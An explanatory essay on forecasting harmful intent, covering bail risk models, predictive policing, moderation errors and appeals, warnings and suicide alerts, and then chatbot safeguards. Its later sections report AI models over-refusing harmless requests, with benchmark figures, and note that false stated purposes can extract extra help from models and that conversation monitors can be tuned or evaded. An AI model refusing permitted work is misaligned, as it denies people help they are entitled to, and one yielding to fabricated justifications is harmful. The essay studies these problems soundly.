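A court that stops using risk scores still has to forecast, because a judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial must guess whether that person will return to court. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) compared judges' guesses with those of a machine-learning model, using records of hundreds of thousands of arrests in New York City between 2008 and 2013.

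The comparison is difficult because nobody knows whether a jailed defendant would have returned to court. The researchers used the fact that strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. They took the defendants whom lenient judges had released, whose later behaviour was on record, and used the model to select which of them to jail until the number jailed matched a stricter judge's. They could then check whether the model's selections would have prevented more missed court dates than the stricter judge's decisions.

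By using a model's predictions of which defendants would miss court, judges could have cut failures to appear by up to 24.7% while jailing the same number of people, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in failures to appear. The judges had released almost half of the defendants whom the model placed in the riskiest 1%, and 56% of those released did not return to court. The study also found that the model could achieve similar gains while reducing racial disparities in who went to jail.

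This is a strong argument for prediction because it compares software with what courts actually do. Missing court was also fairly common. About 15% of released defendants did it, so a good model could find groups in which most people would. The study gives no evidence that the model could have identified the few defendants who would kill someone.

The gains are simulated, though, and real courts may not achieve them. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), Megan Stevenson studied Kentucky, which made judges consider a risk score in 2011. The share of defendants released rose only slightly, and the increase faded as judges returned to their old habits. Software may also add little in some cases. In *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (2018), Dressel and Farid found that COMPAS was right about 65% of the time, while groups of people recruited online were right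 67% of the time after reading only a short description of each defendant. A formula using only age and number of past convictions did as well as COMPAS.

### Arguments against forecasting individuals

In *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan argued against predictive optimization in general, which they define as using machine learning to predict what will happen to individuals and making decisions about them on that basis. They examined eight consequential examples, including COMPAS, and found that the same objections applied to all of them.

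The paper objects that a good prediction may not lead to a good decision. For example, a forecast that a defendant will miss his court date doesn't show whether to jail him or text him a reminder. Developers also predict what they can measure, such as arrests, instead of the crime they care about. The model may be used on people who differ from those in its training data, and much of a person's future depends on events that no data could contain. People also need a real way to challenge a decision, but providing one removes much of the saving in time and money that made the software attractive.

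Many of these objections also apply to judges, who guess from incomplete information and are harder to test than software. The paper responds by putting the burden of proof on developers, who usually promise greater accuracy and fairness and should have to show both before anyone relies on their product. That demand is reasonable when a mistake can put someone in jail, but much less compelling when a forecast is used only to decide who gets a reminder first.

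Bernard Harcourt, a legal scholar, argued in *Against Prediction* (2007) that police can increase crime by acting on forecasts, even accurate ones. Suppose a small group commits 100 crimes a year and a much larger group, with a lower crime rate per person, commits 450. The police shift their attention to the small group. If its members have few other ways to earn money, their crimes may fall by only 5%, to 95. The larger group notices that it is being policed less, and its crimes rise by 4%, to 468. Total crime has risen from 550 to 563, although the police correctly identified the group with the higher rate.

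Whether profiling backfires depends on how strongly each group responds to policing, which the police seldom know. Harcourt's argument therefore shows that a group's higher crime rate is not enough to justify profiling it, but not that profiling usually backfires. The evidence on targeting places is less worrying. Mohler and colleagues cite research finding that extra patrols in high-crime spots displace only part of the crime, so the total still falls.

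Harcourt also described a ratchet, which is the feedback loop applied to people. If police stop one group more often, that group's share of arrests grows beyond its share of crime, and the arrest figures then seem to justify even more stops. He recommended more random selection in policing, partly because random checks show how common an offence is among people nobody suspected.

### What carries over to chat monitoring

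The feedback loop can occur at a chatbot company too. If reviewers read only the accounts that the software flags, and the company trains its next classifier on what they find, the training data will include almost no examples of the dangerous users the software misses. If the software often flags a particular slang, for example, reviewers will confirm many violations in that slang, while violations in other language go unread.

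A company can correct this more easily than a police department can. The police have no record of what happens on a street without a patrol, but the company has stored the conversations it did not flag. It could ask reviewers to read a random sample of them and weight each case by how unlikely it was to be chosen. Users in the sample, nearly all of them harmless, would lose some privacy, so the company should remove their names first. The correction would work poorly for rare dangers, which would need an enormous sample.

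Chouldechova's formula applies unchanged to chat monitoring. If one in 10,000 users is dangerous in one group and one in 100,000 in another, a monitor with equal precision and sensitivity for both groups would have different false positive rates. The rate for harmless members of the first group would be about ten times that of the second. Both rates might be tiny, but with hundreds of millions of users the difference could affect many people, and a company that reports only an overall error rate would hide it.

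The bail study suggests a way to check decisions about bans and referrals. A company could assign flagged accounts to its reviewers at random and find out which reviewers are stricter. It could then follow the accounts that lenient reviewers left open to see whether stricter ones would have closed the right accounts. This would work for later violations on the platform, which are fairly common and visible to the company, but not for murder, which is too rare and usually happens where the company can't see it.

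The forecasting programs in Shreveport and Chicago show the risk of acting without a plan. Officers received a map in Shreveport and a list of names in Chicago, and had to decide for themselves what to do with them. OpenAI's referrals to police could fail in the same way if an officer receives alarming messages with no advice on how to approach the person who wrote them.

Crime forecasts differ from chats mainly in their evidence. COMPAS and Chicago's list relied largely on records that other people had made, and McDaniel could not have changed his past arrests. A chat contains the user's own recent words, sometimes about the act that the company fears. A user who describes a specific plan has given evidence about himself that no list based on arrests could contain. The poor results of those lists are therefore a weak argument against acting on such a message.

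His words can still mislead, but the chatbot can ask him what he means, which Chicago's model could not do with the people it scored. A company loses this advantage when it judges users by their active hours, their topics or their resemblance to earlier offenders. Flagging the job applicant who has never mentioned violence would be much like putting him on Chicago's list, and he would have as little chance as McDaniel had to anticipate it.

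## What does content moderation show about acting early?

Online platforms have removed millions of posts and closed millions of accounts, so there is far more data on their mistakes than on those of chatbot companies. Most of this data concerns things people have already done, such as uploading a video. Forecasts will probably be wrong more often than these decisions, because a moderator can examine the video but a forecaster has to guess at something that doesn't exist yet. Platforms have also tried a few milder, earlier steps, such as asking people to reread an angry reply before they send it. A large randomized trial found a small benefit from that prompt, but the evidence for the other early steps is much weaker.

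### YouTube's automated removals in 2020

YouTube's software may act alone when it is highly confident that a video breaks the rules. In most cases, according to YouTube, it only flags the video, and a trained reviewer decides. In March 2020 the pandemic sent many reviewers home. Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020) reports that the company knowingly chose to let the software remove more harmless videos rather than leave more harmful ones online.

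YouTube removed 11.4 million videos between April and June, up from 6.1 million in the previous quarter, according to Tubefilter (2020). Users appealed about 320,000 of the removals, and YouTube reinstated half of the appealed videos. MyJoyOnline, citing the Financial Times, reported that this was roughly double the usual share.

Users appealed about 3% of YouTube's removals, and the videos reinstated on appeal made up 1.4% of everything it took down. The true error rate must be higher than 1.4%, since some people with a good case never appeal. It is probably well below the roughly 50% reversal rate among appealed removals, because people who know they broke the rules have less reason to appeal.

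The change from one quarter to the next is more informative. Appeals doubled, from about 160,000 to 320,000. If a quarter of appeals normally succeed, successful appeals rose from about 40,000 to 160,000. The 160,000 additional appeals therefore produced about 120,000 additional successes, so about three-quarters of them were justified. Lockdown may also have changed what people uploaded and how readily they appealed, but the most likely explanation is that the extra removals were much more doubtful than the ones YouTube would have made anyway. A company that lowers its threshold should therefore check the precision of the added flags, because the average over all flags will make the change look better than it was.

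YouTube could defend its choice because it can restore a removed video. It also hired more staff to handle appeals, and by September it was bringing reviewers back.

### Appeals in the European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act gives users a right to challenge moderation decisions and requires large platforms to publish the results. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed to them, or almost 50 million. The share was later higher, at 39% of 45.3 million decisions fully or partly reversed in the second half of 2025, according to the platforms' own reports, which Maynard totalled in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*.

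| Service | Complaints | Share reversed |
|---|---:|---:|
| SHEIN | 515,000 | 93.5% |
| Google Shopping | 2.3 million | 90.3% |
| Amazon | 427,000 | 67.1% |
| TikTok | 15.4 million | 46.2% |
| Snapchat | 131,000 | 11.8% |
| YouTube | 7.0 million | 9.6% |

These percentages are hard to compare. SHEIN may make careless decisions and correct them generously, while YouTube may decide more carefully or be more reluctant to admit a mistake. YouTube also issued about 1.5 million suspensions for "manifestly unfounded complaints" in the same six months, which could discourage valid complaints as well as unfounded ones. Google Search received 17.8 million complaints and published no outcomes.

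Outside reviewers check the platforms' judgment of themselves. Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body certified under the Act, lets users challenge decisions by Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and other platforms for free. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) covers more than 10,200 decisions made in the year to March 2026. The centre saw the disputed content in nearly 3,000 of these cases and disagreed with the platform in 59% of those. In the other 72% of cases, the platform never sent the content, so the centre ruled for the user by default.

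Default rulings are evidence of poor cooperation, but they don't show that the platform was wrong. If the centre counted them, its figure would rise from 59% to 88%. They probably also explain why Maynard found that platforms lost 85.5% of out-of-court disputes in late 2025, while the Commission reported 52% for the first half of that year.

When the centre could see the content, it overturned 52% of removals and 63% of decisions to leave reported content up. Under the platforms' rules on violence and crime, it overturned 12 of 20 removals and 138 of 183 decisions to leave content up. People bring only the decisions they object to, so these figures are weak evidence about moderation in general. But they show that the same platforms were too strict in some cases and too lenient in others, which changing the threshold alone would not fix.

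Account suspensions are the closest equivalent to a chatbot ban, and they proved the hardest to check. The centre received more than 5,000 eligible requests to review one, but platforms supplied enough material for it to decide fewer than 150. It overturned 35% of those suspensions. For each suspension, it asks only for the last post that supposedly broke the rules, and platforms often said they could not find it. If a company banned someone because of a forecast, there might be no such post. The reviewer would need the forecast and the evidence behind it, which companies would probably be less willing to share than a deleted post.

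### Parents reported over medical photographs

Some mistakes are much harder to undo. In August 2022, Kashmir Hill described in The New York Times how Google had reported two fathers for photographs they took for their children's doctors. One of them, a San Francisco man she called Mark, noticed in February 2021 that his toddler's penis was swollen. A nurse asked for pictures before a video consultation, and the doctor prescribed antibiotics. Mark's phone automatically copied the pictures to Google's servers, where software flagged them as possible child sexual abuse material.

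Google closed Mark's account two days after he took the pictures. He lost his email, contacts and photographs of his son's first years. He also lost his phone number, because he used Google's mobile service, and without it he couldn't receive security codes for other accounts. The San Francisco police obtained his searches, messages, location history and files, and concluded that no crime had occurred. The investigator had been unable to reach him because his phone number and email address no longer worked. Mark sent Google the police report, but the company refused to restore his account.

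The other father, in Houston, had a similar experience after a paediatrician asked for pictures of his son. He was buying a house at the time, and his mortgage broker became suspicious when he suddenly had to change his email address. The police cleared him too, but he didn't get his account back either.

Google was judging finished acts in both cases, since the pictures existed, but it got their purpose wrong. Matching files against a list of known abuse images would not have flagged the fathers' pictures, which were new, but Google also used a classifier to look for new material, and a human reviewer then checked the flag. Google told Hill that its reviewers had not noticed a rash or redness in Mark's photographs. They had apparently not seen the messages from the doctor's office, which would have explained the images. The police had those messages and reached the right conclusion, but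 only after searching through Mark's private life.

Two cases can't establish an error rate. Google disabled more than 270,000 accounts over such material in 2021, and it was probably right about many of them. The two cases are better evidence of how badly attempts to correct a mistake can fail. Mark could not get his account back even with a doctor's record and a police finding in his favour, which is far more than most wrongly flagged people could produce.

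### How many reports the police can use

American companies report suspected abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which passes the reports to police forces around the world. Software finds most of the material. Ireland's police received 4,192 of these reports in 2020, according to figures the Irish Council for Civil Liberties obtained from them. The police confirmed abuse material in 852 (20%) and considered 409 cases (about 10%) strong enough to act on. Another 471 (11%) contained no abuse material. The council objected that the police had kept data about people they had already cleared.

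The confirmed cases and the clear mistakes together make up less than a third of the Irish reports, so they don't show exactly what share of the reports were correct. In Germany, the Federal Criminal Police Office received 205,728 reports from the American centre in 2024 and classed 106,353 of them, or 52%, as relevant under German criminal law. Some of the rest probably described something that is illegal in the United States but legal in Germany, so not all of them were software errors.

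A precision of 52% would be extraordinarily high for a forecast of violence. It is possible here because the evidence is usually a file that software can compare with known files and an officer can open, while there is no comparable file for an attack that someone may carry out in the future.

Better software can improve these figures without missing more abuse. In November 2026 OpenAI released a classifier for abuse images, which it trained with help from the American centre and offers free to approved organizations. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports that OpenAI tested the classifier on images uploaded by users. The company estimated that it would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones. Each flag would therefore be about twice as likely to be correct. In 2020, by contrast, YouTube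 removed more videos, and many of the additional removals were wrong.

People still need to check the new classifier's flags. At fal, a company that runs image-generating models for developers, reviewers confirmed that 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags showed previously unknown abuse material. At the video company invideo AI, one flagged case in four led to a ban. The two companies counted different things, but a classifier's precision on one service may still not hold on another.

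### Asking people to reconsider a reply

A platform can also step in before a reply is posted. *Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2021) describes a trial in which Twitter's software scored English-language replies when people tried to send them. If a reply seemed offensive, a randomly chosen half of the 219,052 users saw a prompt asking whether they wanted to review it. They could edit it, delete it or send it unchanged. The other half saw no prompt.

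Over six weeks, users who could receive prompts sent an average of 5.80 offensive replies each, 6.4% fewer than the 6.20 in the other group. The total number of replies did not fall, so the prompts apparently didn't discourage people from joining conversations. Users sent 69% of the prompted replies unchanged, cancelled 9% and revised 22%. In a sample of 100 revisions, 37 were milder than the original, 3 were worse, and another 18 only disguised a swear word, for example with asterisks.

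The prompt seems to have had some effect on what people wrote later. About 12.9% fewer users in the prompted group composed five offensive replies during the trial (the paper's discussion gives 20% for five or more). Strangers' answers to the prompted replies were also offensive slightly less often (2.9% compared with 3.1%). But people got used to the prompt, cancelling 11% of replies the first time they saw it and a smaller share each time after that.

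Twitter's flags were very accurate because it was judging drafts and didn't need to predict what users would write. Before the trial, five people read each of 1,929 flagged replies, and in 95% of cases a majority of the five considered the reply toxic. The few users who saw the prompt by mistake could dismiss it with one click.

The same software chose which drafts to interrupt and counted the offensive replies afterwards, so a disguised swear word that it missed would have looked like an improvement. But people disguised words in only about 4% of prompted replies, and they cancelled or toned down about 17%, so most of the effect is probably real. Twitter funded the trial and employed all three researchers while it ran.

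### Warning people about a tense discussion

*Thread With Caution* (Chang, Schluger and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2022) tested a warning based on an actual forecast. Its browser extension, ConvoWizard, used CRAFT, the model that raised false alarms in more than half of the civil Reddit discussions in an earlier test. When someone on the forum ChangeMyView clicked "reply", the extension estimated how likely it was that the discussion was about to turn uncivil and showed a red warning if the estimate passed 0.55. Every five seconds as the person typed, it showed an updated estimate of whether the draft would raise or lower the tension.

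Forty-seven volunteers used the extension for a month and filled in a survey. Fourteen of them also completed a two-month experiment in which the extension randomly showed or hid its warnings for each post. The researchers compared 334 pairs of replies, matched by author and estimated risk. When people saw a warning in a tense discussion, they spent 9% longer on their reply (about 190 seconds instead of 174) and asked more questions. CRAFT's estimate of the risk tended to fall slightly while they wrote, whereas without a warning it tended to rise.

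Chang and colleagues did not measure whether the discussions stayed civil, though keeping them civil would be the main reason to use such a tool. The falling estimates are weak evidence that they did, because the volunteers could see the colours change and some said they reworded a reply until the warning went away. The results also may not apply to people who want a fight, who might treat a red warning as encouragement. The participants had volunteered for a study of civility, and the researchers turned away people with no history on the forum to keep out trolls.

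Despite the tool's mistakes, about 77% of the volunteers found it at least somewhat useful, and 54% thought it had stopped them from posting something they would have regretted. But 62% said false positives were a common problem, while 34% said the same of missed tension. One complained that "it seemed to say everything was in danger of tension". Another stopped paying attention because the advice on drafts kept changing, which suggests that users can suffer from alarm fatigue, as can the staff who review flags.

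Writers could tolerate so many false alarms because they faced no penalty. Only they saw the warning, its wording avoided blame, and they could ignore it.

### Warning people who search for abuse material

The reThink project addressed a much more serious harm. Since February 2021, people in Britain who search the pornography site Pornhub for terms associated with child sexual abuse have seen a warning that such material is illegal. In March 2022 the project added a simple chatbot, which offered to connect them with Stop It Now, an anonymous service for people worried about their sexual thoughts or behaviour. According to the Internet Watch Foundation, the British charity that ran the chatbot, Pornhub's owner, Aylo, keeps the list of more than 28,000 banned terms that trigger the warning. The project responds to a search the user has already made, although its purpose is to change what the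 person does next.

*reThink Chatbot Evaluation* (Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues, 2024) found that these searches became less common. They made up 0.101% of all searches on Pornhub in Britain in July 2021, with the warning alone, and 0.080% in July 2022, with the chatbot as well, a drop of about a fifth. When the project switched the chatbot off in July 2023, the share was 0.088%. This suggests that the chatbot helped, but Pornhub did not assign it to users at random, and other things may have changed over the two years. The researchers also had no data from before the warning began, so they couldn't measure the warning's own effect.

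Almost 82% of the sessions that triggered a warning triggered only one. Scanlan and colleagues suggest that many of these people stopped searching for abuse material, but acknowledge that some may have moved to another site, and that a person who came back on another device or in a private window would count as a new session. More than two-thirds of the sessions lasted less than a day, so the lack of a second warning is weak evidence that someone stopped searching.

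Few people accepted the offer of help. The chatbot appeared about 2.8 million times, and the evaluation links it to 1,656 requests for information and 490 visits to the Stop It Now website. The helpline identified 46 people who had probably come because of the project. They contacted it at least 68 times, or about once for every 41,000 appearances. Others may have called without mentioning the project. Each appearance costs almost nothing, so the chatbot could still be worthwhile if it persuaded even a few of those callers not to abuse a child.

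Some warnings reached the wrong people. Many of the banned terms are explicit, but others are ambiguous, and one user told the chatbot that the search had been an accident. Although the warning imposed no penalty, several callers were very distressed and feared that they were on a watch list or would go to jail. The chatbot was poor at calming people down because it could only choose from prepared answers. About a fifth of users typed to it instead of pressing its buttons, and it mishandled half of the typed conversations in the sample that the researchers read.

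OpenAI took advice from Scanlan and the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, which runs Stop It Now, when designing the warnings it announced in November 2026. If someone tries to find abuse material through ChatGPT, it shows a message about the consequences and where to get help. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI also removes the conversation and, for 24 hours, pauses the user's access to everything except specialist support. Repeated attempts can lead to longer pauses, a ban and a report to the authorities.

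The reThink results support the message more than they support the pause. Pornhub let people carry on using the site, and even those whose first action was a banned search usually stayed to watch legal videos. A pause may make the warning harder to ignore, but it may also drive people to a service that gives no warning. OpenAI could test whether the pause helps by showing everyone the message after a first attempt and pausing a random half of them.

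Wrongly flagged people also have more to lose on ChatGPT. Someone describing abuse they suffered as a child could lose the conversation and a day's access when they badly needed a sympathetic answer. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have jointly commissioned guidance on how to respond to people who disclose abuse, so they are at least aware that such conversations need care. OpenAI has also joined Lantern, a programme for platforms to share signals about child exploitation. This may help catch offenders who move between services, but it could also spread a mistaken flag.

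### Facebook's suicide alerts

Facebook's suicide-prevention system is the closest precedent for what chatbot companies now do, because it acted on predictions and could lead to a police visit. In 2017, the company began using software to look for signs of suicide risk, and that November it extended the system to most of the world except the European Union. The software scored posts and live videos, and also considered friends' comments, because a comment such as "Are you OK?" can be a better sign of risk than the post itself. Trained reviewers then decided whether to send the person information about sources of help or, if the danger seemed imminent, to contact local emergency services.

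A year later Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, wrote that the company had helped first responders reach about 3,500 people worldwide in the past year, nearly ten a day. Facebook did not disclose how many of them had been about to harm themselves, how many were taken to hospital against their will, or how many users killed themselves after the software missed them. Without these figures, it is unclear whether the visits saved hundreds of lives or very few.

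In December 2018 Natasha Singer described one of these visits in The New York Times. Facebook had called the police in Ohio about a woman who wrote that she was walking home and intended to kill herself. She told the officer she had no such thoughts, but he said she had to go to hospital anyway and drove her there for an assessment. She may have been hiding a real plan, in which case Facebook and the officer may have saved her life. If she was telling the truth, she went through a frightening evening because of her post, and Facebook would still have counted the visit as a success.

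Ian Barnett and John Torous argued in the Annals of Internal Medicine in 2019 that the system resembled medical research and that Facebook should be much more open about how well it worked. The company could have asked emergency services what they found at each visit, or followed up with people who agreed to take part. It could also have tested its less urgent interventions by randomly varying which kind of help a user saw first. A hospital that wanted to screen its patients this way would normally have to plan such a study before it began, but Facebook introduced its system across most of the world without publishing one.

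## Can a system avoid guessing at intent?

A system can rely much less on guesses about users' intentions, but no method eliminates guessing entirely. A company can limit what any answer contains, ask users what they want, increase caution gradually, or reserve sensitive help for people whose identity it has checked.

Two hypothetical users make it easier to compare these methods. One is a novelist who asks how a character might poison her husband. The other is a man who plans to poison his father and asks, on different days, which foods affect a heart medicine, what doctors check when an elderly patient dies at home, and how long it takes to settle an estate. Each of his questions is harmless on its own, and many people who care for an elderly parent could ask all three.

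### How often models refuse harmless requests

Wrong guesses about intent often lead to over-refusal. The first test set devoted to the problem, XSTest, contained 250 handwritten safe prompts that resembled dangerous ones. OR-Bench extended the approach to 80,000 prompts. Its developers compared 32 models and found that the safer ones tended to refuse more harmless requests, as Weidener, Brkić and colleagues recount in *RefusalBench* (2026).

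Current models rarely fail XSTest, but they still refuse many prompts in harder sets. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, gave six models prompts that the sets' compilers considered harmless. The table shows the share each model refused in August 2026.

| Model | XSTest | OR-Bench-Hard | FalseReject |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 6.2% | 15.7% |
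| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6% | 32.8% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8% | 9.9% | 26.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8% | 25.9% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4% | 19.3% | 27.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4% | 7.0% | 15.2% |

Anthropic describes Opus 5's over-refusal rate as among the lowest of any recent model. That description fits the refusals the model wrote itself, but a separate classifier blocked another 17.4% of the OR-Bench-Hard prompts. Counting both, users of Opus 5 would have received no answer to almost a quarter of these prompts, a larger share than with GPT-5.6 Sol or either Gemini model.

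These rates are far above the 0.05% that Anthropic reported for its Constitutional Classifiers on real traffic, because the test prompts are designed to look dangerous. They matter most to people such as nurses, security engineers and crime writers, whose everyday questions resemble those prompts.

Models that refuse a larger share of dangerous requests still tend to refuse a larger share of harmless ones. *SSP-Bench* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.84 between the two, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The Qwen 3.5 models scored 98–99% on safety but answered only 78–84% of harmless prompts.

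A high refusal rate doesn't mean a model is good at recognizing danger. Weidener and colleagues gave 19 models the same 141 biology prompts, some about ordinary human proteins and others about dangerous pathogens and toxins. Refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. Grok 4.20 was the best at telling the risky prompts from the harmless ones, although it ranked seventh by refusal rate. So it seems models could avoid at least some over-refusal without giving more dangerous help.

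Companies also have a commercial reason to reduce guessing at intent. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the testing firm Vals AI recorded refusals on nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) quotes the founder of a company whose customers wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced that biology questions triggered about 85% fewer "fallbacks", in which a less capable model answers instead.

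### What happens when users explain themselves

Refusal rates miss answers that are polite but nearly empty. *Useless but Safe?* measures those too. Its researchers paired each of 398 harmful-looking requests with a harmless purpose. In one example, a user who asks how to impersonate a celebrity on social media turns out to be taking a marketing course. For each request, the researchers listed the information the user would need, about 18 items on average, and removed any that could help someone do harm. A language model then played the user in conversations with 14 models, and a second language model checked which items the answers contained.

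The models' first answers supplied 10.5% to 37.6% of the items. When the user stated the harmless purpose in the first message, the answers supplied 25.1% to 72.1%. The models therefore had much of the missing information but withheld it because they misread the request.

In longer conversations, the researchers varied what the user said next. The table shows how much of the list the model included in its next answer, compared with that model's average.

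| User's follow-up | Difference, in percentage points |
|---|---:|
| Explains the purpose without asking again | +16.4 |
| Asks again and includes the purpose | +14.9 |
| Moves to a related harmless topic | +8.6 |
| Objects to the refusal or rewords the request | −7.1 |
| Hesitates ("Hmm, let me think") | −14.9 |
| Acknowledges the answer ("I see, okay") | −16.1 |

A user who gets annoyed by a refusal and argues will therefore usually get less help than one who calmly explains. The researchers take the last two rows as a sign that models grow more suspicious of users who hesitate. A simpler explanation is that "I see, okay" contains nothing for a chatbot to answer.

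Explanations also led to more harmful answers. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the share of conversations containing at least one harmful answer rose from 7.9% after the first message to 12.2% by the end. With Qwen3-Next-80B, it rose from 9.4% to 65.0%. Harmfulness rose less when users gave no explanation, so the extra chances for a mistake in a longer conversation don't account for the whole increase. Conversations that began with a flat refusal ended up about as harmful as the others.

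Every user in this test was honest. Someone with a harmful purpose who pasted in the same explanation would get the same extra help.

### Limiting the answer instead of judging the person

OpenAI tries to avoid guessing at intent with safe-completion training, which it introduced with GPT-5. It had trained older models to judge whether a request was acceptable, then comply fully or refuse. In OpenAI's fireworks example, the older model o3 gave detailed figures for an ignition circuit when the request sounded technical but refused a blunter request for the same figures, so a user could get the dangerous information just by changing the tone.

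Safe-completion training begins with examples of three kinds of response. The model answers harmless requests fully. If full details would be risky, it gives general information without usable instructions. When it can't safely help even in part, it refuses, briefly explains why and suggests an alternative. The model then practises, and OpenAI scores each response with a simple formula:

reward = helpfulness × safety

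Both scores run from 0 to 1, and the reward is their product. Suppose a full set of dangerous instructions scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, a flat refusal scores 0.1 and 1, and a general explanation scores 0.6 and 1. The rewards are 0, 0.1 and 0.6, so the model learns to give the general explanation. A response that scores 0 for safety earns no reward, however helpful it is.

OpenAI tested the method by comparing two versions of a small model that differed only in their safety training. Human reviewers rated 90% of the new version's answers safe, compared with 87% for the old one. They preferred the new version for helpfulness in 53% of comparisons and the old one in 30%. But in a separate automatic test, helpfulness improved only slightly on harmless and ambiguous requests. It improved most on malicious requests, where the new version gave informative refusals instead of flat ones.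 The method therefore seems to have improved refusals more than it reduced over-refusal.

It also made the remaining mistakes less serious. Among unsafe answers to biology prompts, 14.7% of GPT-5's could cause moderate or severe harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. GPT-5 is a stronger model in other ways, so its safety training may not explain the whole difference.

This method suits the novelist well. Her scene needs a victim with believable symptoms, a doctor who suspects the wrong illness and a detective who notices something odd. The chatbot can supply all of that to anyone and leave out the dose and the means of avoiding detection. The novelist loses some accuracy, but she can invent a dose. A real poisoner who asked the same question would learn little of use, so the answer doesn't have to depend on which of them is asking.

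People who need exact details lose more. For example, GPT-5 refused to calculate the fireworks circuit and referred the user to manufacturers' data and a licensed professional, which is inconvenient for a user who is already licensed. The model must also still make some judgment about intent, because OpenAI wants it to refuse even general information to a user who clearly states a harmful aim.

Limiting answers does nothing about the man who plans to poison his father. No answer he receives contains anything dangerous enough to leave out.

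### Asking the user

A chatbot that is unsure about a request can also ask a clarifying question. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 raises concerns about a user's end goal earlier in a conversation than previous models did, for instance by asking about it. The model still over-refuses. In Anthropic's tests of cybersecurity coding, it refused malicious requests more reliably than its predecessor but also refused harmless requests more often.

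The main difficulty is that users can easily lie about their purpose. Suppose that 1% of the people who ask a sensitive question mean harm. If they are as likely as everyone else to say they are writing a novel, the claim has a likelihood ratio of 1, and 1% of those who make it still mean harm. The claim might be informative at first, if few people who mean harm think of it. But once they learn that it gets better answers, they have more reason to make it than anyone else.

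Some models refuse more often when users offer certain justifications. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) reports this effect for cybersecurity defenders who stated that they had authorization. The paper suggests that such a statement may mark the request as sensitive, or that models have learned to associate it with attackers, who often falsely claim authorization. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) describes a similar effect in small models when users cited legal authority.

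These results seem to conflict with *Useless but Safe?*, in which explanations led to more help. One possible reason is that the marketing student's explanation changed what a useful answer would contain, while a claim of authorization only gives a reason to hand over the same sensitive material.

Questions are therefore most useful when the user's reply determines what the answer should contain. A chatbot could ask the novelist whether the scene follows the poisoner or the detective. Either reply helps it write a better scene, and neither is a reason to reveal a dose, so it matters little whether she is telling the truth.

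The chatbot would rarely ask the man who plans to poison his father such a question, because nothing he asks looks suspicious. If it did, he could say he was looking after his father.

### Responding by degrees

Guo, Xu and Ritter (2026), in *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions*, combine several of these responses in a system called TrajSafe. A small language model reads the conversation before each answer and can send private advice to the chatbot. It has five kinds of response:

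- let the chatbot answer normally, perhaps with a caution
- ask about the user's purpose
- limit the detail or change the framing of the answer
- steer the conversation towards a safer goal
- refuse

To train and test TrajSafe, the researchers built HarmAmp, a collection of 432 malicious and 446 harmless scenarios. They divided each scenario into a plan of about four steps, which a simulated user followed. During training, the system tried two alternative responses at each turn and continued the conversation from both, so it could learn how each one affected later answers. It never saw the label that marked a user as malicious or harmless, but the training reward depended on it:

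reward = ½ × (1 − harm) + ½ × intervention score

With a harmless user, the intervention score is 1 if TrajSafe never intervenes and less than 0.3 if it does. With a malicious user, the score is 0 if TrajSafe never intervenes and 1 if it intervenes once or twice, and it drops by 0.3 for each further intervention.

The formula counts a clarifying question and a refusal as equally large interventions. Training with it therefore discourages TrajSafe from intervening often, but does not directly favor gentler interventions. Even so, the trained system often questioned or redirected malicious users instead of refusing.

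The next table compares it with gpt-oss-safeguard, a model from OpenAI that checked each user message. The harmless requests came from OR-Bench-Hard.

| Chatbot model | Protection | Malicious conversations with a harmful answer | Harmless conversations with a refusal |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 86% | 9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | gpt-oss-safeguard | 30% | 55% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | TrajSafe | 10% | 12% |
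| GPT-5 mini | None | 14% | 12% |
| GPT-5 mini | gpt-oss-safeguard | 6% | 53% |
| GPT-5 mini | TrajSafe | 1% | 15% |

TrajSafe gave better protection and refused far fewer harmless users. A less strict version of gpt-oss-safeguard, which also checked the chatbot's answers, reduced refusals with GPT-5 mini to 17% but let harmful answers through in 11% of malicious conversations. The refusal figures exclude harmless users who got a needless question or a vaguer answer. TrajSafe intervened on about 5% of turns in harmless conversations, so such cases were probably uncommon.

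TrajSafe still guesses at intent, though a wrong guess often means only that the user is asked a question. It may also infer intent less than its developers believe. In one of their examples, a parent wants to secretly install spyware on a 16-year-old's phone. TrajSafe intervened on the two messages that revealed the secrecy, but not on the three that sounded like ordinary parental control. Guo and colleagues present this as evidence that it tracks intent. But the same parent wrote all five messages, and a system that had recognized the plan might have stayed cautious throughout. TrajSafe seems instead to have judged each message separately.

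With the novelist, a system like this could limit its answer or ask about the scene, and refuse only if she kept asking for a working method.

### Checking who the user is

A company can also make lying harder by checking users' credentials before it gives them sensitive help. Suppose 10,000 people say they are biologists, and 100 of them are impostors who mean harm. If the company believes everyone, it admits all 100 impostors. A check that passes 80% of genuine biologists and 1% of impostors admits 7,920 biologists and one impostor, but it also shuts out 1,980 genuine biologists.

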